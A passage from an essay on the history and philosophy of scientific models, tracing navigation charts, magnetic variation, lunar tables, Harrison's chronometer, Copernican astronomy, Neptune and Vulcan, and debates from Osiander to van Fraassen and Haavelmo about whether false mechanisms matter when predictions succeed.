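The Flemish mapmaker Gerard Mercator found a better solution in his world map of 1569. He left the meridians parallel, so east–west distances were still too long by a factor of the secant of the latitude, and he stretched north–south distances to match. If both stretch by the same factor at every point, the chart preserves angles, and a constant course is a straight line. Cotter finds no evidence that Mercator understood the underlying mathematics. The parallels on his map are too far out of place for him to have calculated their spacing from trigonometric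 tables.

The English mathematician Edward Wright worked out the correct spacing. Each small step north has to be longer on the chart than on the globe by the secant of its latitude, so the distance from the equator to latitude φ on the chart is the sum of all the secants up to φ:

*M*(φ) = ∫₀^φ sec θ dθ

Wright added up the steps by hand. *Origin of Meridional Parts*, an article in the *Hydrographic Review*, explains that he started with steps of one degree, using the secant at the upper end of each step. This gives a distance of 58.19 equatorial degrees to the 50th parallel, instead of the exact 57.91. He used steps of ten arcminutes for the table in his 1599 book. For the second edition, in 1610, he repeated the sum in steps of one arcminute, up to 89°59′. At latitude 70° the error in this second table is only 0.8 parts in 5,966.

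On a Mercator chart, the navigator at 50° N measures the 600 miles against the latitude scale on the side, at the ship's latitude. A degree of latitude is drawn there about 1.56 times as long as at the equator, so 600 miles correctly covers 15.6 degrees of longitude.

Mercator's chart still distorts the Earth. Greenland looks about as large as Africa, though Africa is really some 14 times its size. But the distortion follows a known rule, so navigators can correct for it. Even so, they were slow to adopt the chart. William Barlow, who wrote a book on navigation in 1597, complained that ignorance still kept Mercator's map hidden almost thirty years after its publication.

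The plane chart had the wrong geometry. Like the pendulum formula, it is an approximation with a calculable error, so a navigator can use the secant of the latitude to work out where the chart stops being good enough. He could not have learned this from a long record of safe voyages to the Canaries. Nobody needed a theory of causes to find or correct the fault, so plane charts are not evidence that a false mechanism is dangerous.

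### Why the compass needle strayed

A compass needle rarely points to true north. Sailors call the angle between the needle and true north the variation, and at London in 1580 it was about 11 degrees east. A captain who ignores an error that large will be about 115 miles off course after sailing 600 miles.

William Gilbert, physician to Elizabeth I, argued in *De Magnete* (1600) that the Earth is a giant magnet, and that a compass needle would point true north everywhere if the Earth were a perfect sphere. But the Earth's surface is uneven, and he believed that the continents contain more of the magnetic substance than the oceans. He concluded that a needle near a coast turns slightly towards the land.

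He tested this on a small globe of lodestone, a naturally magnetic rock, with a crumbled hollow on one side that he compared to the Atlantic. Short pieces of iron wire near the edges of the hollow leaned towards the intact stone around it, while a wire in the middle pointed straight at the pole.

The explanation also fitted what sailors had found. Needles pointed east of north from Guinea to Norway, where the land is to the east, and west of north off North America from Florida to Newfoundland, where the land is to the west. In the western Azores, in between, they pointed to true north. Gilbert also used sailors' findings against rival theories. If a magnetic mountain in the far north were pulling every needle, the variation from true north would change regularly from place to place, but ships near Novaya Zemlya found that it switched suddenly from east to west.

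Because the continents stay where they are, Gilbert concluded from his theory that the variation at any place would never change unless a continent broke up like the legendary Atlantis. To demonstrate this, he put a small needle on an uneven lodestone and found that it always settled at the same angle. But he watched a solid stone for only a short time, so the experiment could not test whether the inside of the Earth changes over decades.

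The evidence against him came from measurements near London. In 1580 William Borough measured the magnetic variation at Limehouse as about 11°15′. In 1622 Edmund Gunter, professor of astronomy at Gresham College, found no more than 6°13′. People first blamed Borough for the difference. Henry Gellibrand, who later held Gunter's post, admits in *A Discourse Mathematical on the Variation of the Magnetical Needle* (1635) that some of his circle had done so too quickly. He recalculated part of Borough's work with better tables of the Sun and an allowance for the bending of light in the air, and his result of about 11°16′ confirmed the old measurement.

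In June 1634 Gellibrand and several friends took new measurements at Deptford, in a garden where Gunter had also worked. They measured the Sun's height with a quadrant of six-foot radius. They used two new needles and brought Gunter's own in case the difference lay in the instrument. Gellibrand also magnetised one needle again with a second lodestone to check whether the choice of lodestone mattered. All the needles agreed. The variation was about 4 degrees, and he found the same three weeks later in a village in Kent. It had fallen by more than 7 degrees in 54 years. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, he should share the credit with John Marr, one of the friends at Deptford.

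Gellibrand wrote that he had never heard of anyone questioning Gilbert's claim, and earlier in the same book he had repeated Gilbert's account of the continents and the sea. He did not replace it with another theory, and he left open whether the change came from the magnet, the Earth or both.

### The ageing of Halley's chart

If variation had stayed constant over time, sailors might have been able to find their longitude by measuring it and comparing it with a chart. The astronomer Edmond Halley took command of a small naval ship, the *Paramore*, partly to investigate this method. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Longitude Legends* recounts that his first voyage ended early after a dispute with his officers. On his second, in 1699–1700, he sailed in a figure of eight around the Atlantic.

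Halley's chart of 1701 was the first in print to join points of equal variation with curved lines. Halley knew about Gellibrand's discovery and, unlike some compilers of declination tables, he dated his findings. In a note printed on the chart, which Wakefield (2005) quotes in *Halley's Quest*, he wrote that the lines follow what he found on a voyage in 1700.

The chart's accuracy declined quickly in some places and hardly at all in others. Mountaine and Dodson, in *A Letter to the Right Honourable the Earl of Macclesfield* (1757), collected more than 50,000 observations, many from the logbooks of the navy and the East India Company, and tabulated the variation at six dates between 1700 and 1756.

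| Place | Variation in 1700 | Variation in 1756 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° N, 60° W (near Barbados) | 5° E | 5° E | none |
| 15° N, 20° W (near Cape Verde) | 1° W | 9° W | 8° |
| 10° S, 5° W (South Atlantic) | 2¼° W | 12¾° W | 10½° |
| 10° S, 60° E (Indian Ocean) | 17° W | 7¼° W | 9¾° |

A captain who tested the old chart only near Barbados would have found no error in it after 56 years. If he had then used it to correct his compass in the South Atlantic, he would have gone about 110 miles off course for every 600 he sailed.

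The effect on longitude was worse. In 1700 the variation along the equator in the Indian Ocean fell steadily from 17½° W at longitude 50° E to 2½° W at 100° E. One degree of variation therefore corresponded to about 3⅓ degrees of longitude, or 200 miles. At the rate of change in the last row of the table, the chart would be off by one degree in about six years. By 1756 the pattern itself had changed. Mountaine and Dodson found easterly variation from 80° to 90° E and westerly variation on both sides of it, so the same reading could now occur at two different longitudes.

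They offered no theory of the cause. They doubted that a single uniform law could explain such irregular changes, and concluded that someone would have to repeat the survey at regular intervals "so long as commerce and navigation subsist among us". Even if a philosopher found a rule for predicting the variation, they wrote, testing it would still require a new survey. Their 1756 chart held up well for a few years. Ross and Mountayne, in *A Letter from Mr. William Mountayne* (1766), compared it with readings taken aboard a warship in 1760–1762 and found that the two agreed "pretty well", allowing for the time that had passed.

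Gilbert's model is the failure at sea from this period that most directly supports the argument about mechanism. It agreed with much of what sailors had measured around 1600, but it gave the wrong cause. Earth's magnetic field comes mainly from constantly changing flows of molten iron deep inside the planet, and the continents have little to do with it. Two people with the same measurements from 1600 would have agreed about the compass variation at London that year, but if only one of them had known about the moving iron, they would have disagreed about the variation in 1634.

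One objection is that a sailor with no theory would probably also have assumed that the variation stays the same. Even so, the theory gave people a reason to be confident in the assumption and to suspect the old measurements when new ones disagreed. A better objection is that the remedy did not require knowing the right mechanism. Mountaine and Dodson managed without it by measuring repeatedly. Geophysicists now know much more about the cause, and they still revise the standard model of Earth's magnetic field every five years.

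### One arcminute of the Moon, thirty of longitude

Navigators find longitude by comparing the local time with the time at a reference point, such as Greenwich. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so if it is noon on the ship when it is 3 p.m. at Greenwich, the ship is 45 degrees west of Greenwich. A navigator can find the local time from the Sun, but until the late eighteenth century it was hard to know the time at Greenwich while at sea.

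One solution was to use the Moon as the clock. It moves past the stars by about its own width every hour, so its distance from a given star is different at every moment. If an almanac lists these distances by Greenwich time, a navigator can measure one with a sextant and look up the time. The German astronomer Regiomontanus published the principle of this method, called lunar distances, as early as 1474 (Sadler, 1949, *Astronomy and Navigation*), but it did not become practical for almost three centuries.

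The problem was that the Moon is a slow clock. Its distance from the Sun changes by about 30.5 arcminutes an hour, while the Earth turns through 15 degrees, or 900 arcminutes. An error in the Moon's position therefore becomes a much larger error in longitude:

900 / 30.5 ≈ 30

An error of one arcminute in the Moon's tabulated position makes the longitude wrong by about 30 arcminutes, or 30 miles at the equator. The best tables of the early eighteenth century could be wrong by five arcminutes or more. An error of five arcminutes would put a solar eclipse prediction about ten minutes out, which mattered little to most people, but it would put a captain's position near the equator 150 miles out. The measurement had to be just as accurate as the table, since an error of half a degree, which was normal in Albo's sights, would put the longitude wrong by 15 degrees.

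In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method that could find longitude to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. The lunar-distance method could meet that standard only if the combined error of the table and the measurement was no more than one arcminute.

Isaac Newton had already explained why the Moon's motion is irregular. The Sun pulls on the Earth and the Moon by slightly different amounts, and the difference changes as the Moon orbits. But neither he nor his successors could calculate the effects accurately enough from the theory alone. Newton's calculation in the *Principia* accounted for only about half of the movement of the Moon's perigee, its closest point to the Earth. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut resolved the discrepancy in 1749.

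Tobias Mayer, an astronomer at Göttingen, combined the theory with observations. Gravitational theory gives the Moon's longitude as a steadily growing angle plus a series of corrections that rise and fall at different rates. With modern values rounded to the nearest arcminute, the largest are:

longitude = *L* + 377′ sin *l* + 76′ sin(2*D* − *l*) + 40′ sin 2*D* + 13′ sin 2*l* − 11′ sin *l*′ + …

*L* is where the Moon would be if it moved at a steady speed. The other letters are also angles that grow steadily: *l* is measured from the Moon's perigee, *D* is the average angle between the Moon and the Sun, and *l*′ is measured from the Earth's closest point to the Sun. The theory shows which combinations of angles belong in the list, but it was less reliable on the size of each correction, so Mayer adjusted the sizes to fit observed positions of the Moon.

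Mayer published his first tables in 1753 and later sent an improved version to London. James Bradley, the Astronomer Royal, compared them with his own observations and found errors of no more than about one and a half arcminutes. In 1765 Parliament awarded Mayer's widow £3,000. Nevil Maskelyne, who later held Bradley's post, used Mayer's tables to produce the first *Nautical Almanac*, for 1767. Sadler dates the modern period of navigation from that year.

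The older tables failed because they were not accurate enough. Many had passed every test based on eclipses and calendars, but the new use required about thirty times the accuracy. This failure alone doesn't show that a false mechanism was to blame. Mayer's success is better evidence that knowing the mechanism helps. Someone who only fits numbers can choose from unlimited corrections, just as an astronomer can keep adding circles. Theory narrows the choice to the corrections that gravity produces. But Mayer also needed fitted numbers, so a defender of "it just needs to work" can fairly credit them with half of his success.

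### Harrison's clock

The strongest case for the defender comes from the other solution, which was to take Greenwich time to sea. John Harrison, a carpenter's son from the north of England, spent decades building clocks that could keep time on a moving ship. He finished his fourth, a large watch now called H4, in 1759. A captain who carried it needed no theory of the Moon and no long calculation. The model he relied on was a single rule:

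Greenwich time = time on the watch + (daily loss × days since the last check)

To win the full prize, the watch had to stay within two minutes of the correct time on a voyage of about six weeks, after allowing for its known daily loss or gain. This means an average error of less than three seconds a day.

The first sea trial began in November 1761, when Harrison's son William took the watch to Jamaica aboard HMS *Deptford*. Before they left, observers at Portsmouth had found that it was losing 2⅔ seconds a day. After 81 days, it was about 5 seconds slow after correcting for this loss, which is little more than a mile of longitude. Without the correction, the error would have been more than three and a half minutes, or nearly a degree. The Board of Longitude, which judged the prize, was not satisfied. The result might have been luck, because nobody had agreed on the daily rate in advance and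 the longitude of Jamaica was uncertain.

The Board made the second trial stricter. William Harrison declared the watch's rate before he sailed to Barbados aboard HMS *Tartar* in 1764. Maskelyne and another astronomer, Charles Green, went ahead to determine the island's longitude from the moons of Jupiter. After 47 days the watch was wrong by 39 seconds, or just under 10 arcminutes of longitude, about a third of the error the prize allowed.

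These trials are a good example of how to test something by its results, because the judges did not need to understand the watch. The Board tried it on the kind of voyage captains would use it for, fixed the prediction beforehand and had an independent way of knowing the right answer.

Harrison understood that a steel balance spring weakens as it warms. Without compensation, a watch loses about ten seconds a day for each degree Celsius, so in the tropics, 15 degrees warmer than home, it would lose two and a half minutes a day. Harrison added a strip of brass and steel that bent with the temperature and adjusted the spring. His watch removed the need for a theory of the Moon, but to build it he had to learn what makes a watch run fast or slow.

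The Board also wanted to know how the watch worked. In 1765 it agreed that H4 had kept time well enough, but it paid only half of the prize, and only after Harrison took the watch apart and explained it. The commissioners made the other half depend on whether people could make more of the watches, because a single one is of little use to a navy with hundreds of ships. Maskelyne then tested H4 for ten months at Greenwich, where it ran fast and irregularly. He concluded that captains could not rely on it to keep the longitude within a degree over six weeks. Harrison protested that the trial was unfair, and Parliament paid him most of the remaining money in 1773.

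The best evidence in Harrison's favour came from K1, a copy of H4 made by the watchmaker Larcum Kendall. James Cook took it on his second voyage, from 1772 to 1775, which went from the tropics to the Antarctic ice, far beyond the conditions of the trip to Barbados. K1's daily rate never exceeded eight seconds, and Cook came to trust it completely. The design worked in new conditions, but its good record was not the only reason to expect this, because Harrison had made H4 to cope with changes of temperature. The expedition also carried three timekeepers by another maker, John Arnold, which performed much worse.

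Cook did not rely on K1 alone, and the astronomers on board observed lunar distances and checked the watch ashore whenever they could. Later captains measured each chronometer's rate in ports of known longitude, and those who could afford it carried at least three so that they could tell if one went wrong, and which. HMS *Beagle* sailed in 1831 with 22. Many ships had only one, and Sadler writes that seamen distrusted their chronometers enough to keep checking them against the Moon. The *Nautical Almanac* printed lunar distances until 1908.

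## Whether false hypotheses give themselves away, from Osiander to van Fraassen

In 1543 a printer in Nuremberg published Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*, which described the Earth as a planet moving around the Sun. The book opens with an unsigned note to the reader, whose author wrote that an astronomer's hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable", and that if calculations based on them agree with observations, "that alone is enough".

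The author was Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran theologian who was overseeing the printing. He argued that astronomers cannot discover the true causes of the motions they see, and that more than one hypothesis often gives the same motion. For example, an off-centre circle and a centred circle with a small epicycle both explain the unequal seasons. Osiander thought an astronomer should choose whichever is easier to grasp. The economist Milton Friedman later defended economic models on similar grounds.

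Osiander also thought that the accepted hypotheses had absurd consequences. Ptolemy had put Venus on a large epicycle to explain why it swings from one side of the Sun to the other. If Venus gets 40 degrees away from the Sun, the radius of the epicycle must be sin 40°, or 0.64, of the distance from the Earth to its centre. The ratio of the planet's greatest distance to its least is then:

(1 + 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 4.6

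In the epicycle model, Venus should look more than four times as wide at its closest as at its furthest. Osiander wrote that the experience of every age refutes this, yet astronomers kept using the epicycle because it correctly predicted the direction in which Venus would appear.

Copernicus did not share this view. In his dedication to the Pope, he wrote that if earlier astronomers' hypotheses had been true, everything that followed from them would have been confirmed. Johannes Kepler later identified Osiander as the author of the note and accused him of hiding his real opinion to calm the theologians. The French physicist Pierre Duhem disputed this accusation in *To Save the Phenomena* (1908), quoting a letter of 1541 in which Osiander told Copernicus that he had always regarded hypotheses as a basis for calculation and not as articles of faith. According to Linda Hall Library's *Andreas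 Osiander*, this was the standard position among astronomers at the time.

Cardinal Robert Bellarmine held a similar view. In April 1615 he replied to the friar Paolo Foscarini, who had sent him an essay defending Copernicus. In the reply, which INTERS reprints as *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo's Claim in favor of Heliocentrism*, Bellarmine saw no danger in calculating what we see by assuming that the Earth moves. He considered it a different matter to show that the Earth really moves, and he doubted anyone could. If someone did prove it, he wrote, the Church would have to take great care in explaining the passages of Scripture that appear to contradict it.

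Bellarmine treated Copernicus's system as a calculating device and the older one as fact. He wrote that a passenger leaving harbour sees the shore move and corrects the error, but that no wise man needs to correct his impression that the Sun moves, because he "clearly experiences that the earth stands still".

### How accurate the rival tables were

Their predictions gave astronomers little reason to choose Copernicus's system over Ptolemy's. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), the historian Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century almanacs with modern calculations of where the planets were. The almanacs' errors were about the same size before and after Copernicus, reaching about five degrees for Mars in both periods.

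The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the period, ran into this problem in August 1593. Gingerich (2011), in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*, reproduces the figures from his logbook:

| Source | Longitude of Mars | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Copernican tables | 342°00′ | 4°07½′ too small |
| Tycho's observation | 346°07½′ | |
| Ptolemaic tables | 351°26′ | 5°18½′ too large |

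Five degrees is ten times the width of the full Moon. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* describes another occasion, when Tycho checked two almanacs against the positions of four planets. The Ptolemaic almanac was more accurate for Venus and Saturn, and the Copernican one for Mars and Jupiter.

Copernicus's system wasn't simpler to calculate with, either. Gingerich counted 18 circles in it for the motions in longitude, against 15 in Ptolemy's. Around 1504, Copernicus noted in his own copy of the old tables that Mars was two degrees from its predicted place and Saturn one and a half, but he never gave these errors as a reason for moving the Sun to the centre. In an earlier lecture, *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* (1974), Gingerich suggests this was because Copernicus knew he could fix them by changing the numbers in the old system.

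The two systems performed alike because they share most of their geometry. To get from the Earth to Mars, an astronomer can add two arrows:

Earth to Mars = (Earth to Sun) + (Sun to Mars)

In Copernicus's system, these arrows come from the orbits of the Earth and Mars. Ptolemy added similar arrows in the opposite order, with the large circle corresponding to Mars's orbit and the epicycle to the Earth's. Mars's epicycle is about two-thirds the size of its large circle, and the Earth's orbit is about two-thirds the size of Mars's.

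Copernicus's system fixed the relative sizes of all the planets' orbits, because the Earth's orbit contributes to the apparent motion of every planet. In Ptolemy's system, an astronomer could double both of a planet's circles without changing its direction, so directions alone did not determine its distance. Fixing the relative sizes made no difference to anyone who only wanted to know where to look for Mars, but it gave astronomers more statements to check, and Kepler's reply to Osiander depends on such checks.

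### Kepler's reply

Kepler first answered Osiander's argument in the *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596). He developed his answer around 1600 in the *Defence of Tycho against Ursus*. Nicolaus Ursus was an astronomer who held that hypotheses are fictions, and Tycho had accused him of plagiarism. Kepler did not finish the *Defence*, and it stayed unpublished until the nineteenth century.

Kepler accepted that a person can reason correctly from false premises to a true conclusion. Suppose someone believes that all fish breathe air and that whales are fish. Both beliefs are false, but they imply that whales breathe air, which is true. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* quotes, Kepler wrote that this happens "only by chance", when someone combines an error with another proposition that happens to yield the truth. The same beliefs also imply that trout breathe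 air, but a trout taken out of water suffocates.

Kepler cited the proverb that liars need a good memory. He argued that a false hypothesis may give the right answer to the question it was devised for, but will eventually give a wrong one as people apply it to a wider variety of cases.

The two ways of explaining the unequal seasons look like a counterexample, since they give the same position for the Sun every day. Kepler replied that such hypotheses agree because of what they have in common. Here, both combine the same steady rotation with the same fixed displacement, so they trace the same path. He thought that hypotheses that really differ will have different consequences in physics, even if they have the same ones in geometry. Astronomers missed these differences because they considered only geometry.

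Kepler's work on Mars is one of the best examples of his own argument. Ptolemy's off-centre circle makes the Sun's distance vary twice as much as it really does, an error that never mattered for a noon sight. In Copernicus's system, it became an error in the Earth's position, which astronomers need to work out where Mars will appear. When Mars is close, a small displacement of the Earth shifts Mars's apparent position a great deal.

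Kepler suspected that Copernicus had the Earth's orbit wrong, because Copernicus had made the Earth the only planet that moves at a constant speed. Kepler believed that the Sun drives the planets, so he expected the Earth to speed up when it was closer to the Sun, like the other planets. He checked this with Tycho's observations of Mars. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is 43 days short of two orbits. Two observations made 687 days apart therefore show the same point from two different places, and with enough of them Kepler could trace the Earth's path. He found that he had to halve the distance between the Sun and the centre of the Earth's orbit. Gingerich writes that this cut the largest errors for Mars from nearly five degrees to about half a degree. Kepler's ellipses later reduced them to about two arcminutes.

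This supports Kepler's view that an error in one place will show up in another. It is weaker evidence for the value of knowing the true mechanism, because the mechanism Kepler proposed was wrong. He had no concept of inertia and thought the Sun had to keep pushing the planets. The astronomer David Fabricius also told him that a set of circles could fit the observations as well as the ellipse did. Kepler still made progress by looking for a cause and testing what it implied against very good data.

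Kepler also could only say that some question would eventually expose a false hypothesis. A person who relies on one needs to know which question will expose it, and when.

### The size of the Moon

A model can succeed on one question and fail on a closely related one, as Hipparchus's theory of the Moon did. Hipparchus placed the Moon on an epicycle and chose the epicycle's size to fit eclipses, which happen only at new and full Moon. Ptolemy found that the theory worked at those times but could be off by more than two and a half degrees when the Moon was half lit.

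He solved the problem by bringing the whole epicycle closer to the Earth at half Moon, so that it would look larger. In his units the epicycle has a radius of 5.25. Its centre is 60 units away at new and full Moon, and 39.4 at half Moon. The greatest angle by which it can shift the Moon is therefore:

at new and full Moon: sin⁻¹(5.25 / 60) = 5.0°

at half Moon: sin⁻¹(5.25 / 39.4) = 7.7°

This is close to what astronomers observe. But the same numbers also determine the Moon's distance, which ranges from 39.4 − 5.25 = 34.1 units to 60 + 5.25 = 65.25 units. Carman gives Ptolemy's greatest distance as just over 64 Earth radii, which makes the least about 33.5. The Moon should therefore look 1.9 times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, and a half Moon could be a full degree across. The Moon's apparent width actually varies by only about 14 percent.

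The theory also makes the Moon's parallax too large. If the Moon were 33.5 Earth radii away, its parallax on the horizon would be 102 arcminutes, while the true value is never much more than 61. A navigator who trusted Ptolemy's distance when correcting the Moon's altitude could make an error of 40 miles.

Kepler's test works here, and anyone could have carried it out without instruments, but astronomers used Ptolemy's theory for more than a thousand years because they mainly wanted the Moon's direction. In the fourteenth century, Ibn al-Shatir of Damascus greatly reduced the variation in the Moon's predicted distance by adding another small circle, and Copernicus later used the same arrangement. This made the predicted distances much more accurate but did not help explain why the Moon moves as it does. The failed prediction showed that something in Ptolemy's theory was false without revealing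 the cause.

### The phases of Venus

Venus shines by reflected sunlight, so its shape as seen from Earth depends on its position relative to the Sun. Ptolemy's followers usually put its epicycle between the Earth and the Sun. There, its lit side would mostly face away from us, and we would never see more than a crescent. If they had put the epicycle beyond the Sun, we would never see a crescent.

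In late 1610 Galileo watched Venus through a telescope and saw it change from a small, nearly full disc to a large crescent. That is possible only if Venus goes around the Sun, passing behind it and then between the Sun and the Earth. Ptolemy's model can't produce both shapes, whether Venus's epicycle is placed nearer than the Sun or farther away.

Telescope observations also showed that the consequence Osiander had called "absurd" was true. Venus's apparent width changes by a factor of about six. People had not noticed because Venus is only about one arcminute across even at its widest, close to the limit of what the eye can make out, and because it is a thin crescent at its closest, so it brightens less than its size would suggest. Checking a hypothesis against a related question works only if people have the right answer to that question.

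Galileo's observations refuted Ptolemy's arrangement but did not establish that the Earth moves. Tycho had published a system in 1588 in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. The Earth, the Sun and Venus have the same relative positions in this system as in Copernicus's, so Venus must go through the same phases.

Tycho had earlier tried to decide between Ptolemy and Copernicus by measuring the distance to Mars. In Ptolemy's system Mars is never closer than the Sun, while in Copernicus's it comes within half that distance. Tycho planned to measure Mars's parallax by observing it in the evening and again before dawn, after the rotation of the Earth (or the sky) had changed his line of sight. Astronomers then believed the Sun was about 1,200 Earth radii away, which would make Mars's greatest parallax about 3 arcminutes in Ptolemy's system and 6 in Copernicus's.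 Tycho's instruments could detect that difference. But the Sun is about 20 times further away than they believed, so the true parallax was far too small for him to measure.

In 1587 Tycho nevertheless got a result that matched Copernicus, and wrote to several colleagues to announce it. Gingerich explains that the match came from errors in Tycho's table of how the atmosphere bends light. Tycho found the mistake after making a new table and stopped mentioning the measurement. Even a correct result would not have shown that the Earth moves, because Mars comes equally close in Tycho's own system.

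Kepler correctly predicted that physics would distinguish between hypotheses that geometry could not. Under Newton's laws, a heavy Sun cannot circle a light Earth, and Bradley's discovery of aberration in the 1720s, more than a century after Kepler's *Defence*, gave direct evidence that the Earth moves. In the meantime, the false picture of what moves in Tycho's system would not have caused any errors in predicting the positions of planets.

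### Neptune and Vulcan

If a false mechanism can give the same predictions as a true one for so long, a user may wonder what the true one adds. The usual answer is the discovery of Neptune. By the 1840s, Uranus, which William Herschel had discovered in 1781, was about two arcminutes from the position predicted by Newton's theory. An almanac maker could have corrected the table for a while with the kind of adjustment Newcomb called a makeshift.

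Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England instead assumed that the theory was right and that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They worked backwards from the discrepancies to calculate the planet's position, which nobody could have found from an adjusted table for Uranus. Le Verrier sent his result to Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory, and on 23 September 1846 Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place.

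Luck played some part in this. Le Verrier's predicted planet was about twice as massive as Neptune, and its average distance from the Sun was 36 times the Earth's, while Neptune's is 30 times. The two errors partly cancelled, as Kepler said errors sometimes do. The predicted direction was right for the years that mattered, but would have been badly wrong decades later.

Le Verrier used the same reasoning on Mercury. The known planets did not fully explain the motion of its orbit, so in 1859 he proposed that one or more small bodies were circling the Sun inside that orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, soon reported that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and in 1860 announced a planet that became known as Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but it did not exist.

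When an observation disagrees with a theory, either the theory is wrong or the data put into it are incomplete. An undiscovered planet explained the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit, though some astronomers had wondered whether gravity weakened differently at that distance. Mercury's discrepancy arose because Newton's law of gravity was wrong, as Einstein showed in 1915. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the size of the discrepancy or by the theory's record, which was even better in 1859 than in 1846.

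In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law. In Newton's theory gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the exponent is exactly 2. If it is instead 2 + *d*, with *d* very small, an orbit turns by an extra 180° × *d* each time the planet goes around. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so Hall could account for the missing 43 arcseconds by making *d* about 0.00000016:

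415 × 180° × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.012° ≈ 43″

The new exponent fitted Mercury because he had chosen it to do so. But the same law has to hold for the Moon, which goes around the Earth about 1,337 times a century. Its orbit should then turn by an extra 139 arcseconds:

1,337 × 180° × 0.00000016 ≈ 0.039° ≈ 139″

By 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled out a change that large. Hall's law failed about nine years after he proposed it, in the way Kepler described.

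The search for Vulcan shows that a well-supported theory of causes can lead people to look for something that doesn't exist. But astronomers could also use the theory to work out where to look and what they should see, which made it possible to find out that Le Verrier was wrong.

### Duhem, van Fraassen and the argument from miracles

Duhem wrote in 1908 that logic was on the side of Osiander and Bellarmine. He mainly criticized Galileo, who, Duhem thought, had assumed that refuting Ptolemy would prove Copernicus right. Duhem objected that this works only if there is no third possibility, and Tycho's system was one. To prove a hypothesis from its success, an astronomer would have to show that no other conceivable hypothesis would do as well, which nobody has ever done.

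Duhem's argument is correct, but its standard is certainty. Someone deciding whether to rely on a theory usually needs to know how likely it is to hold, and the argument doesn't show that all successful theories are equally likely to be true.

Duhem also conceded a good deal to Kepler. He thought the Copernicans had been working, without seeing it clearly, towards the important principle that a single set of hypotheses should account for planets, tides and falling stones together. He accepted this requirement but still regarded the hypotheses as "mere mathematical contrivances". So Duhem and Kepler would both have told an astronomer to try a hypothesis on everything it might apply to, but they disagreed about whether to believe it if it passed.

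The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this position its best-known modern form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. A scientist who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate. She can use a theory of electrons to design experiments and explain results without deciding whether electrons exist.

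Van Fraassen's standard is much stricter than "it just needs to work". An empirically adequate theory must be right about every observable event, past and future, whether or not anyone observes it. Ptolemy's theory of the Moon fails this standard because it implies that the Moon's apparent size varies much more than it does. Success on the cases tried is only evidence of empirical adequacy, and anyone who relies on a theory in new conditions has to go beyond that evidence, even if they don't believe in the theory's mechanism.

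Realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, reply that van Fraassen leaves the success of science unexplained. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that does not make this success a miracle. If gravity did not exist, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that Le Verrier could use the theory of gravity to find a planet.

Van Fraassen answered that scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones we have are bound to be successful, just as the species we see are the ones that survived. This explains why our current theories fit past observations, but not why a theory selected for its success with known planets should then lead someone to an unknown one.

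The philosopher Colin Howson pressed another objection, that the argument leaves out how many false theories there are. Suppose scientists consider 1,000 theories, 10 of them are true, and all the true ones pass a test. If 5 percent of the false ones also pass, that adds about 50, so only about one in six of the successful theories is true. The proportion is much higher if the test is hard to pass by luck. A random guess would place a planet within one degree of its true longitude about once in 180 tries. Only five or six false theories would pass such a test by luck, and nearly two-thirds of the successful ones would be true. The figures are invented, but they show why a surprising prediction like Neptune's position is better evidence than a long series of ordinary ones.

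The main objection to the realists comes from history. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed successful theories that scientists later found to be false. One was the theory that light is a wave in the ether, a material thought to fill all of space. Augustin Fresnel entered his version for a prize in Paris in 1818. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, which he thought was absurd. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. The prediction was as surprising as Neptune's position, yet physicists now believe there is no ether.

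Realists such as John Worrall have replied that physicists kept the part of Fresnel's theory that produced its success. His equations for how much light glass reflects survive in modern physics, where they describe electric and magnetic fields instead of vibrations in a material. On this view, the ether was like the sphere in celestial navigation, a false part of the model that did not affect the predictions.

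This is hard to know in time. Navigators can tell which parts of their sphere are harmless because astronomers have a better theory to compare it with, but nineteenth-century physicists had no better theory of light. They thought waves needed a medium, so the ether seemed the part of the theory they could least do without. James Clerk Maxwell, whose equations later replaced Fresnel's account, wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in the 1870s that there could be no doubt the ether existed.

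## Whether assumptions matter if predictions are good, 1944 to 2020

Governments set taxes and interest rates without waiting for economists to agree on how an economy works, so economists have had to judge doubtful models while people were acting on them. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain one danger of relying on such models. Suppose someone drives the car along a flat, dry road and measures its top speed at each throttle setting. The measurements may give a very accurate formula, which is all a driver needs to keep to a certain speed. But the formula doesn't explain how the engine works, and it may fail if a working part of the car changes.

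Hoover (2012) writes in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* that economists widely regard Haavelmo's essay as the founding document of modern econometrics, the statistical study of economies, but have read it in very different ways.

### Autonomy

An invented car with simple numbers shows what Haavelmo meant. If the pedal's position is in centimetres and the speed in kilometres an hour, let

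engine's push = 100 × pedal

drag = 5 × speed

The car reaches its top speed when the push equals the drag, so speed = 20 × pedal, and pressing the pedal down 4 centimetres gives 80 km/h. If the driver hitches up a trailer that doubles the drag, the same pedal position gives only 40 km/h. A driver who knows only the speed formula has to measure again, but one who knows how push and drag work separately can change the figure for drag, keep the one for push, and calculate the new speed before setting off.

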